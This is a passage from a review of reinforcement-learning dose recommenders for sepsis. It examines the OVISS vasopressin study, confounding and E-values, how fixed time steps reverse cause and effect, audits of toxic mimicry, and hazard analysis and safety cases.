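Mortality is lowest when the doctor's dose matches the program's recommendation, and it rises as the difference between them grows. This pattern appears even though following the program would leave severely ill patients untreated. It arises because sicker patients get larger doses and also die more often.

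Gottesman and colleagues showed the same effect in real patient records. They drew the curves for their learned policy, a policy that picked doses at random, and one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

The way they had grouped the doses contributed to this. Most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every band except the top one is close to zero on an axis long enough to show the largest. Recommending a low or medium dose then looks almost the same as recommending none. Bands of equal width would separate the doses better, but nearly all patients would fall into the lowest few. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to avoid the method and to ask experienced clinicians whether the recommendations make sense.

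Martin-Loeches and Zhang (2026) write in *Precision medicine in sepsis* that lower mortality when doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations does not show that following the program improves outcomes. They want randomised comparisons before anyone relies on such recommendations.

A better concordance analysis would adjust for how ill each patient was at each decision. The most thorough attempt in sepsis is OVISS, a 2025 study.

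### The OVISS study

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025) trained a recommender for a single decision, whether to start vasopressin in a patient with septic shock who is already on norepinephrine. This is the machine-learning model that the 2026 guideline cites. They trained it on 3,608 patients treated at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023, and held back another 628 from the same hospitals. They then tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

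Every hour, the program recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. It does not recommend a dose or when to stop the drug. Its recommendations begin an hour after the onset of shock and end when the patient recovers from shock, leaves intensive care or reaches 120 hours. The program uses 14 hourly features, including blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose, along with fixed details such as age and earlier illnesses.

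Unlike the AI Clinician, it earns rewards along the way. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive care studies, lists the points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| MAP rises from below 65 mm Hg to at least 65 within four hours | +1 |
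| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

In the external hospitals, the resulting rule differed from practice mainly in how many patients would get the drug:

| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
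| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether the doctor's choice matched the rule's recommendation in each hour of care. They then compared the odds of death with matching and non-matching care, using weights meant to balance the two groups on their recorded condition. The adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital with matching care was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died in hospital. If the association were entirely due to the treatment, reducing those odds by 19% would lower mortality to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients.

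Patients whose treatment matched the recommendation also had much lower odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47), but their odds of needing ventilation were no different (1.00). Weighted importance sampling also gave the rule an estimated advantage of 31 reward points (interval 15 to 52), although the interval for the 628 held-back California patients included zero (−48 to 129).

Clinicians interpreted these results differently. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), praises the study and says it points to the "potential superiority of algorithm-guided decision-making" over clinical judgement. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor interviewed in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, thinks OVISS shows only that patients do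 better when vasopressin starts earlier, not that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians. Even her narrower reading assumes that the earlier treatment caused the difference in deaths.

### How strong would an unrecorded factor have to be?

The *E-value* is the minimum strength of association that an unrecorded confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the factors already adjusted for, to explain the whole result.

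The formula uses a risk ratio, and OVISS reports an odds ratio. When an outcome is rare the two are nearly equal, but when it is common the odds ratio exaggerates the difference. Since about two in five of these patients died, the usual approximation is to take the square root. Inverting the ratio first, so that it is above 1, gives

RR = √(1 / 0.81) ≈ 1.11

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

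which is the figure that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. The same calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.91, gives about 1.27. A factor of that strength could make the result statistically non-significant.

To create a false appearance of benefit, a confounding factor has to make matching treatment more likely and death less likely. Kalimouttou and colleagues describe one that increases both matching treatment and mortality by more than 45%, which would hide a benefit rather than create the appearance of one.

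To judge whether 1.46 is large, suppose that a delay in removing the source of infection, for example by draining an abscess, doubles the risk of death, and that it affects 25% of patients whose treatment matched the rule and 40% of those whose treatment did not. Even if vasopressin had no effect, the risk of death among patients whose treatment did not match would be 1.40 / 1.25, or 1.12 times that of the others. This is slightly more than the ratio of 1.11 to be explained.

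Nobody knows whether the real imbalance was that large, because OVISS did not record the source of the infection or when doctors controlled it. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its worked example, adds antibiotics and culture results to the missing factors and concludes that fairly small unrecorded differences could influence the result. The Bottom Line points to bedside information that doctors use when deciding on vasopressin, such as heart ultrasound and how quickly colour returns to a fingertip after pressure.

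Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest another possible explanation when discussing how the rule might improve outcomes. Early vasopressin, they note, may reflect closer attention and more aggressive monitoring. If so, attentive teams also do many other things promptly, and those may be why their patients survive. A program that recommended vasopressin to an inattentive team would not make the team more attentive, so its patients might not see the same benefit.

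### Checks on confounding

Doctors in the Pennsylvania hospitals started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.6, while those in the California hospitals started it at 0.14, which is lower than the median dose at which the rule recommended starting it elsewhere. The program therefore learned from doctors who already started early, and its advice to start earlier is partly advice to practice as the California hospitals did. If hospitals that start early also give better care in other ways, some of the rule's apparent benefit comes from that other care. When Kalimouttou and colleagues added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit to the Pennsylvania analysis, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). They call this consistent with the main result, and the direction is the same, but the confidence interval now includes no effect.

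They also ran two falsification tests, which check for associations that should not exist. In one, they tested whether care that matched the recommendation predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. It did not (1.17, 0.94 to 1.44), but this is a weak test of confounding. Sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones, so the test would find no association even if severity had badly distorted the main result.

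In the other, more useful test, Kalimouttou and colleagues replaced the learned rule with a fixed one, starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock. Treatment that matched this rule was not associated with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). They also tried three simple rules, such as waiting until lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L or norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, and matching these was associated with higher mortality. So the OVISS analysis, unlike the U-shaped curves, does not make every policy look good.

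Murray and colleagues object that the simple rules were a weak comparison because they all start vasopressin later than current evidence suggests. They propose starting it when lactate is above 2, when norepinephrine is above 0.25, or six hours after onset. If one of these rules did as well as the learned rule, hospitals could do without the software.

### Changing the design

Several choices in building the rule had no obvious right answer, and the result depended on them:

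| Analysis | Adjusted odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight for every part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

These results make it more likely that the original rule benefited from a lucky combination of settings, but they do not directly refute it, because each change produces a new rule.

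The reward is the most questionable of these choices. An hour in which everything improves can earn 7 points, so three such hours outweigh the penalty for a death. The Bottom Line notes that, counting only survival time and death, a patient who goes to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores 24 points, the same as a patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. It adds that rewarding improvements over the next several hours counts them twice, because the Q-value already includes future rewards.

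The reward would also tend to make the program recommend vasopressin even if the drug saved no lives. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets staff reduce the norepinephrine dose, and the program can earn a point for each. It may earn three more because the SOFA score for circulation depends partly on the norepinephrine dose. In their healthcare guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues had warned of a similar fault, that a program rewarded only for blood pressure could cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor. The bias towards vasopressin could explain why the rule treats 87% of patients and why its estimated reward is high. It does not explain the lower mortality with matching care, because that analysis counted deaths rather than reward points.

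Murray and colleagues think the equal-weights check was the wrong one because it gave death even less weight. They recommend a version in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death, but Kalimouttou and colleagues reported no such analysis. Murray and colleagues also want discount factors of 0.5 to 0.7, arguing that even 0.90 heavily favours the long term. This criticism is less convincing because, with hourly steps, a factor of 0.90 reduces the weight of a death 24 hours away to 8%, which is already short-sighted for a disease that often kills over days.

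### Few doctors did what the rule advised

Doctors gave vasopressin at some point to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but they started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them (14%). In the external hospitals, doctors gave vasopressin to 3,186 patients and the rule recommended it for 8,884, so at least 64% of the patients with a recommendation never received the drug.

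The odds ratio of 0.81 therefore does not compare thousands of patients treated according to the rule with thousands who were not. An hour also counts as concordant when the rule advised waiting and the doctor waited. Kalimouttou and colleagues partly address this concern, because they found similar results among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin. They found no association among patients for whom the rule never recommended it, or among patients whose doctors had started the drug within 12 hours.

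Rare matches get large weights, so the team capped the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. The Bottom Line calls for information on how many weights reached the cap and how accurately the team's model of clinicians predicted what they actually did.

It also criticises the learning method, fitted Q-iteration, which works much like fitted Q-evaluation except that it assumes the best-scoring action is taken at each later step. The method could choose an action that no doctor had taken in similar patients, and it was not penalised for doing so. Such gaps in the data are less common with two possible actions than with the AI Clinician's 25. But one would expect them where vasopressin is started in mildly ill patients, and the rule extends treatment to many such patients.

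Some of the patients may not have met the formal definition of septic shock. Murray and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably identify the condition in two of the external databases, and the study's own patient data support them. The definition requires a lactate above 2 mmol/L, but the median at onset was 1.8 in both of those databases and 1.9 in the California patients used for training, so more than half started below the threshold. The Boston database shows only 9% of patients ever on a ventilator, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania. This gap probably reflects differences in record-keeping more than differences in care.

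### Other evidence on starting vasopressin early

Treatment that matches a fixed protocol, rather than a machine-learning recommendation, can also look beneficial. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 and to withhold it below that. When doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% of patients died, compared with 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment for severity and patients' other conditions, departing from the protocol was still associated with higher odds of death (odds ratio 2.27, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.85).

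The protocol forbids many of the early starts that OVISS recommends, but the two results conflict less than they appear to. Judging by the reported percentages, about 38 of the 57 patients whose treatment departed from the protocol reached 0.25 but got no vasopressin, and the OVISS rule would probably have recommended it for most of them too. By the same percentages, about 63 of the 98 patients in the protocol group never reached 0.25. Their doctors followed the protocol by not giving vasopressin, and these patients were less ill to begin with. De Nadal warns that confounding may remain and does not infer that the protocol saved lives.

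Randomised trials avoid this problem, but their results have been less encouraging. *VASST* compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus vasopressin in 778 patients and found no survival benefit overall. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that 28-day mortality among the less severely ill patients was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support of earlier treatment, but the test for a difference in effect between the subgroups was inconclusive (p = 0.10).

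Murray and colleagues regard the OVISS benefit as larger than one would expect, given a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and related drugs. But they compare that risk ratio with an odds ratio from OVISS, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Taking the square root of the odds ratio, as before, gives a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is within the trials' interval.

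The VASSPR trial directly tested when to add vasopressin. Its registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho and names the hospital group Intermountain Health as sponsor. Hospitals alternated between a higher and a lower threshold for adding vasopressin. A University of Aberdeen summary gives the lower threshold as the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kg per minute. In October 2026, Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported that Intermountain researchers had found no improvement in survival from giving a septic shock drug earlier. The following month, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported that earlier vasopressin does not reduce mortality.

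VASSPR tested a fixed threshold, whereas the OVISS rule chooses a time for each patient. The rule's defenders can also point out that VASSPR's threshold of 0.1 is lower than the rule's median of 0.20, and that patients in the OVISS data did worse when doctors started even earlier than the program advised, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Still, a rule that treats 87% of patients is not very selective. If earlier vasopressin saved about five patients in 100, as a causal reading of OVISS implies, a lower threshold for everyone should have produced some of that benefit. The remaining argument for OVISS is that it picks the right hour for each patient, but doctors had acted in that hour for only 338 patients.

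## Simulations and audits that exposed hidden errors

Hospital records show what happened after the dose a patient received, but not what would have happened after a different dose. A simulator can show both, because researchers can re-treat the same virtual patient with another dose and compare the outcome with a retrospective method's prediction. Researchers can also audit a finished policy by altering a real patient's record, for example by raising one blood result, and checking whether the recommended dose changes in a sensible direction. Both approaches have exposed errors that the usual scores did not reveal. However, the most informative simulation concerns diabetes, so its findings apply only indirectly to sepsis.

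### How fixed time steps reverse cause and effect

Hospital staff take measurements and change doses at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning methods are designed for one decision per regular time step. Developers therefore usually divide each record into equal intervals and combine the measurements and doses within each one. The AI Clinician, for example, used four-hour intervals.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined how resampling affects the order of events. They studied 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate in reaction to a blood glucose reading above 10 mmol/L, and 2,049 in which staff cut or stopped it in reaction to a reading below 3.9 mmol/L.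 The median reaction time was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one.

A hypothetical patient's glucose averages 7 between 08:00 and 12:00 on 2 units of insulin an hour. At 13:00 it is 15. At 13:14 a nurse raises the insulin to 5 units an hour, which lowers the glucose to 12 at 14:00 and 9 at 15:00.

The program divides the day into four-hour intervals. The average insulin rate between 12:00 and 16:00 is about 4.1 units an hour, and the developer must choose which glucose value to treat as the reason for it. Using readings from the same interval would include the 12 and the 9, which the insulin had already affected. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, and the recommended way to avoid it is to use readings from the previous interval. The program therefore pairs the higher insulin rate with the morning's average glucose of 7. The reading of 15 goes into the 12:00–16:00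 average, which is 12, and the program treats that average as the result of the dose. In the processed data, glucose was normal, the nurse gave more insulin, and glucose then rose. An algorithm trained on enough cases like this will estimate that insulin raises blood glucose.

An earlier account of the work, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), illustrates the same reversal with a simulated patient who eats and then gets a sharp increase in insulin. Averaging the data makes the increase appear to come before the meal.

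More than 70% of the pairs fell inside a single interval, and every such pair gets reversed in this way. The share was already high with one-hour intervals and grew as the intervals got longer, as the reaction times would suggest. If two events are 14 minutes apart, the chance that an interval boundary falls between them is 23% (14/60) with one-hour intervals and only 6% (14/240) with four-hour ones.

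Averaging also hides emergencies, because a dangerously low reading of 3.2 and a later reading of 9.8 average 6.5, which looks healthy. If a nurse changes the infusion three times in an interval, the program receives a single intermediate dose that nobody chose.

Frost and colleagues did not count reversed pairs for vasopressors. But nurses adjust vasopressors quickly too, so the same reversal probably happens in sepsis records wherever developers pair each dose with the previous interval's measurements. For example, if blood pressure drops at 13:00 and the nurse raises norepinephrine at 13:05, the processed data show a patient with good pressure who got more of the drug and then had low pressure.

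### Thirty simulated patients with diabetes

To test whether this matters for treatment, the team used the UVA/Padova simulator, which models how people with type 1 diabetes respond to food and insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems. The team simulated ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, and modified the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours.

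They needed a doctor to learn from, so they trained a program by trial and error inside the simulator and deliberately chose a version that reached only 70–80% of its best performance. It was competent, with room for improvement. Its treatment of the patients produced a dataset of 10 million steps, which the team prepared in four ways:

| Version of the data | What the algorithm learned from |
|---|---|
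| Unprocessed | Decisions at their real, irregular times |
| Interpolated | A separate decision every ten minutes, even when the dose had not changed |
| Two-hour intervals | Averages over two hours |
| Four-hour intervals | Averages over four hours |

The team trained three algorithms on each version, repeating the training 50 times for every combination. Behavioural cloning copied the simulated doctor, while implicit and conservative Q-learning were designed to improve on the doctor without straying far from the recorded doses. The resulting programs then treated six patients not used in training, for up to 48 hours at a time.

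With the unprocessed data, both algorithms designed to improve on the simulated doctor clearly did so. With four-hour intervals, all three algorithms did worse than the doctor they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the unprocessed data. Two-hour intervals reduced performance less, but no program trained on them beat the doctor either. The copying algorithm did especially badly after training on averaged data. Nearly all of its runs ended early because the patient's glucose had gone below 0.6 or above 33.3 mmol/L, so even a program designed only to copy the doctor could be dangerous.

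The team then asked what a developer with only the records would have concluded. They ran fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) on each dataset and compared its predictions with how the programs had performed. For the two algorithms designed to improve on the doctor, the predictions were fairly accurate on the unprocessed and interpolated data. On the averaged data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. A developer relying on that estimate could have taken a program that was worse than current care into a human trial.

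FQE failed here because it learned from the same distorted data as the programs. If a bad dose looks effective in the data, the program recommends it and FQE scores it highly. The failure is especially worrying because it occurred with an enormous dataset and a simulated doctor who had no unrecorded bedside impressions. Sepsis developers have far fewer patients and a great deal of missing information.

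The remedy that Frost and colleagues propose is to keep the real times between decisions and discount by the time that has passed. Mathematicians call this a semi-Markov decision process. The usual learning target changes slightly:

target = r + γ^Δt V(s′)

Here Δt is the time until the next decision, *V(s′)* is the value of the patient's state at that point, and *r* is the sum of the discounted rewards in between. With γ = 0.99 for each ten-minute step, the next state's value is multiplied by 0.99⁶, or 0.94, after an hour and by 0.99¹², or 0.89, after two hours. The programs that beat the simulated doctor used this method. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already applied algorithms of this kind to records of patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. But so far the evidence that the method repairs the damage from averaging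 comes from simulated diabetes.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to sepsis. The diabetes programs received only glucose, insulin, food and the time of day. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may do more harm when there is so little other information, and a sepsis program with 48 features might be more robust. Decision times in the simulator were also random, whereas in a hospital they reflect the patient's condition, because staff come back sooner when a patient is getting worse.

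The four-hour programs had learned to make a decision every four hours, but in the simulator they had to decide either every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours. That mismatch may have caused some of their failure, and a sepsis recommender that gave advice every four hours, as trained, would avoid that part of it. The study does not separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the reversed pairs. It also covers only algorithms that learn the value of doses directly, while the AI Clinician first builds a table of transition probabilities. Reversed pairs would corrupt that table too, but nobody has measured by how much.

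The team's review of the field suggests that many other systems could have the same fault. Of 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026, 43 resampled their data into regular intervals, and only one of the other seven explicitly modelled irregular decision times. Three of the 50 tested their program prospectively in people, two used a simulated environment, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation, the kind of check that missed the problem in the simulator.

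### Shorter time steps in sepsis records

One compromise is to keep regular time steps but shorten them. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours using 18,377 intensive care stays from the older Boston database. They trained each policy the same way and, to compare the policies fairly, converted each one's recommendations so that they could score it on data prepared with any of the four step sizes.

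Survival earned 100 points and death earned none, and they did not discount rewards when scoring. A policy's estimated value is therefore just the percentage of patients expected to survive. The clinicians' policy scored 94.09, since 5.9% of the patients died. These are the results for the more stable of two training methods, with 95% confidence intervals and effective sample sizes (ESS):

| Policy's time step | Value on one-hour data | ESS | Value on four-hour data | ESS |
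|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47 to 97.90) | 48 | 94.87 (92.66 to 96.90) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 (94.12 to 97.98) | 47 | 94.87 (92.65 to 96.80) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (94.03 to 99.39) | 26 | 94.92 (92.53 to 96.73) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 (91.60 to 96.42) | 50 | 94.37 (92.02 to 96.30) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall, but the evidence for this is thin. On the four-hour data, the first three policies score almost the same, and every interval includes the clinicians' score. The strongest evidence for short steps comes from the two-hour policy on one-hour data. Its interval begins at 94.12, just above the clinicians' 94.09, with an effective sample of 47 patients. The four-hour policy has the highest score on the same data, though on an even smaller sample.

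The other training method, which used a neural network to estimate what doctors would do, gave a different ranking. On eight-hour data, its four-hour policy scored 97.08 and its two-hour policy 91.71. Sun and Tang also report FQE estimates, but several of these lie outside their own confidence intervals, so we cannot use them to tell which ranking is right.

The evidence is firmer that shorter steps make a policy harder to evaluate, because each stay contains more decisions on which the doctor and the policy can differ. The test set had about 2,757 stays. The one-hour policies that Sun and Tang selected had an effective sample size of 341 on eight-hour data, 163 on four-hour data and 48 on one-hour data. Developers who shorten the steps to represent care more faithfully therefore have less evidence about whether the policy works.

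Short steps would not remove the reversed pairs either. Sun and Tang pair each state with the doses given in the following interval, which produces the reversals, and Frost and colleagues found plenty of them even with one-hour intervals. None of the four versions kept the real decision times, so the remedy that worked in the diabetes simulator remains untested here. The study also cannot establish whether four-hour steps lead to worse treatment in sepsis, because it has no simulated truth to compare with. It does show that step length affects the policy, as Lu, Shahn and colleagues had also found. The OVISS result was also sensitive to step length, losing its statistical significance with two-hour steps.

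### Learning from the care of dying patients

When doctors and families agree that further treatment is futile, staff may stop vasopressors and focus on the patient's comfort. The patient's lactate is often very high by then. If the records do not mark the switch to comfort care, a program that copies doctors may learn from the many such cases to lower the vasopressor dose when lactate is high, even for patients who could still be saved.

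Ren and Liao (2026) call this error toxic mimicry in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They looked for it in two programs, MedDT and HCT-RL, both trained on the older Boston database. MedDT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It uses up to 24 hours of a patient's measurements and earlier doses to predict the doctor's next dose. HCT-RL is not given the earlier doses, and it learns from patients' outcomes as well as doctors' choices.

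MedDT scored better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its FQE score was slightly higher (65.29 compared with 63.43).

Ren and Liao then set each patient's lactate to the same level throughout the 24 hours, left everything else unchanged and recorded the recommended treatment. They did this for 15 lactate levels, from two standard deviations below the average to five above it. Guidelines advise using lactate to guide resuscitation, so treatment should become more intensive as lactate rises. The treatment intensity recommended by HCT-RL rose steadily, by about 10% in all. The intensity recommended by MedDT fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels and partly recovered at the highest levels.

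Ren and Liao's abstract describes this as a reduction in vasopressor dose. However, the test measured fluid and vasopressor together:

intensity = √(fluid² + vasopressor²)

The fall could have come from either treatment or both. Another of their tests measured vasopressors alone, so it gives clearer evidence about them. They lowered the blood pressure in the patients' records, first alone and then with a rising heart rate and rising lactate, as happens in worsening shock. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply for the patients in worsening shock. MedDT barely distinguished between the two cases, and on newer records from MIMIC-IV it recommended *less* vasopressor for patients in worsening shock than for patients whose only problem was low pressure, which intensive care doctors would not want.

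Ren and Liao inferred that end-of-life care caused the fall in treatment. This is plausible, but they could not check whether MedDT had learned the pattern from patients who had moved to comfort care, because the data do not label those patients. A direct test would be to identify them from the clinical notes, remove them, retrain MedDT and see whether the fall disappears. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude patients whose treatment appeared to have been withdrawn. Ren and Liao based their data preparation on the same method but do not report whether they kept that exclusion.

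The altered patients may also be part of the explanation. MedDT sees earlier doses, and the lactate test left those unchanged. At the top of the range, the program therefore had to advise on a patient whose lactate had been extreme for 24 hours while doctors gave fairly ordinary doses. Some real patients like that are dying, while others may have a high lactate for another reason, such as liver failure, and do not need more vasopressor. Ren and Liao acknowledge that changing one measurement independently of the others is a limitation of the method.

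Their remaining test is less convincing. They added random noise to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and counted any change in the recommended dose as a fault because they considered creatinine not critical to the decision. But some sensitivity to creatinine is reasonable, since kidney failure makes patients with sepsis sicker, and a doctor might well give less fluid to someone whose kidneys cannot get rid of it.

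HCT-RL passed all three tests, so a program with more sensible responses is possible. It is unclear which of its features explains the result, because it differs from MedDT in what data it uses, how it learns and how it values doses. The lactate and blood pressure results also come from a single training run of each program. Passing means only that doses change in the direction the guideline advises, so they could still be far too large or too small. Ren and Liao therefore regard the audit as a screen to use before prospective testing, not as proof that patients will do better.

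Programs that learn from rewards can also undertreat the sickest patients, as Gottesman and colleagues had seen in their own policies. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found a similar bias against aggressive treatment and attributed it to confounding between the amount of treatment and mortality. They reduced the bias with subspace learning and had their program offer several options with a confidence estimate for each. Raising a patient's lactate value and watching the recommended dose should reveal both this bias and toxic mimicry, but the developer still wouldn't know which was responsible. The remedies differ, because removing patients in comfort care doesn't reduce confounding among the remaining patients.

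### Improvements that disappear after correction

Another kind of audit examines the evidence for a policy rather than the policy itself. Recent studies of policies learned from past records had reported results 10–32% better than physicians' decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested five families of algorithm and 14 reward designs on 44,894 patients from a national stroke registry to study treatment with drugs that prevent blood clots. Overall, no benefit held up in these tests. In an experiment that switched sources of confounding in the reward on and off, confounding in the reward for the final outcome was more than enough to account for the whole apparent improvement, and removing it reversed the sign of the estimate.

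The finding may not transfer to sepsis, where the drugs and timescale differ. But sepsis recommenders usually get most or all of their reward from survival, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start. Rhee's procedure would be a useful check on them and requires no new patients.

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a standard check from medical statistics. When researchers weight patients to imitate a fair comparison, the groups should end up with similar recorded characteristics. If they do not, the weights are wrong or the model is missing something. They concluded that either existing studies of learned treatment policies have a high risk of bias or the available balance measures do not work for treatments with many steps. They could not determine which, but they argue that the studies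 cannot be called statistically robust in either case. Unlike the diabetes simulation, this result does not show whether any particular policy is bad.

### Moving a policy to new patients and places

The best-known recommenders were trained on data from intensive care, but patients often get their first fluid earlier, in the emergency department. A 2025 study by Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, concerns moving such models from intensive care to the emergency department. Ren and Liao cite it as independent evidence that policies trained in intensive care run into difficulty in new clinical settings.

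The AI Clinician's design suggests how such difficulty could arise. Suppose the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia has just arrived in an emergency department. She has had no fluid, and most of her blood results are not back. The software fills the gaps with values from similar patients, all of whom were in intensive care, and then assigns her to the nearest of its 750 states. The basic lookup always assigns a state and does not distinguish a good match from a poor one. The recommended dose for that state reflects how intensive care patients fared, and many of them had already been treated for hours.

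Differences in record-keeping can cause the same problem between two intensive care units. If one hospital records ventilator use or infusion rates less completely, the software will put identical patients in different states. Nguyen and colleagues warn that changes in practice over time can also make sepsis software less accurate, and the AI Clinician's training records ended in 2012.

Ren and Liao's test on newer records is more a test of changes over time than of differences between hospitals, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital. They report that the gap between their programs widened on the newer data, with MedDT's sensitivity to noise in creatinine rising to 0.10 while HCT-RL's fell to 0.01, but those figures come from one representative training run. Averaged over five runs, MedDT's sensitivity hardly changed (0.060 on the older data and 0.062 on the newer),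 and the gap widened because HCT-RL's fell from 0.032 to 0.003. The evidence that MedDT gets worse on new patients therefore comes from the blood pressure test, where it began to recommend less vasopressor for patients in worsening shock, and not from the noise test.

Retraining on local records is the natural way to adapt a model to a new hospital, but it requires enough local patients to train the model and still more to evaluate it. Pei and colleagues' inconclusive test in Peking illustrates this difficulty.

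## Hazard analysis and limits built into the software

Safety engineers start with the possible harm, whereas the audits in the previous section started with a finished program and looked for odd behaviour. The engineers list what could injure a patient at each step of care, turn the list into software requirements, test the software against them, and explain in writing why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

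### From hazards to a safety case

A *hazard* is a situation that could harm a patient if nobody controls it. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for hazards in the delivery of vasopressors. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers considered what would happen if staff omitted the drug or gave it unintentionally, late or incorrectly. They found six hazards: no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, a delayed one, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. They left out giving the drug too early because researchers still disagree about when to start, so the analysis does not cover the main risk of programs that advise earlier treatment, such as OVISS.

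The team then traced each hazard back through the steps of care. They found 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change, including a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's calculation error and another patient's test results. Only five concern the design and training of the model, so even a perfect model would leave most of the causes in place. These five became requirements, such as that the description of the patient must contain enough information to control dose changes and that training must penalise hazardous behaviour.

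A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The top claim in Jia and colleagues' example is that the risk from delivering fluids and vasopressors is controlled. Narrower claims about each drug, hazard and safeguard support it, and these rest on evidence such as test results. The team completed the argument for only one of the six vasopressor hazards and left the fluid section empty, so the example demonstrates the method but does not justify using the program.

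In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the University of York's six-stage method for building a safety case. Developers define the model's role in the wider system, write its safety requirements, justify the data, train the model, have it verified independently, and test it again once it is installed. Each stage supplies part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

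Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety claim holds only for a particular system, role and environment. A safety case for a recommender in one intensive care unit would therefore not cover the same software in an emergency department.

AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, in which developers can compare each output with a known right answer. A recommended dose can't be checked this way, and a dose that is harmless by itself may be dangerous after the previous one. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method to judge sequences of actions.

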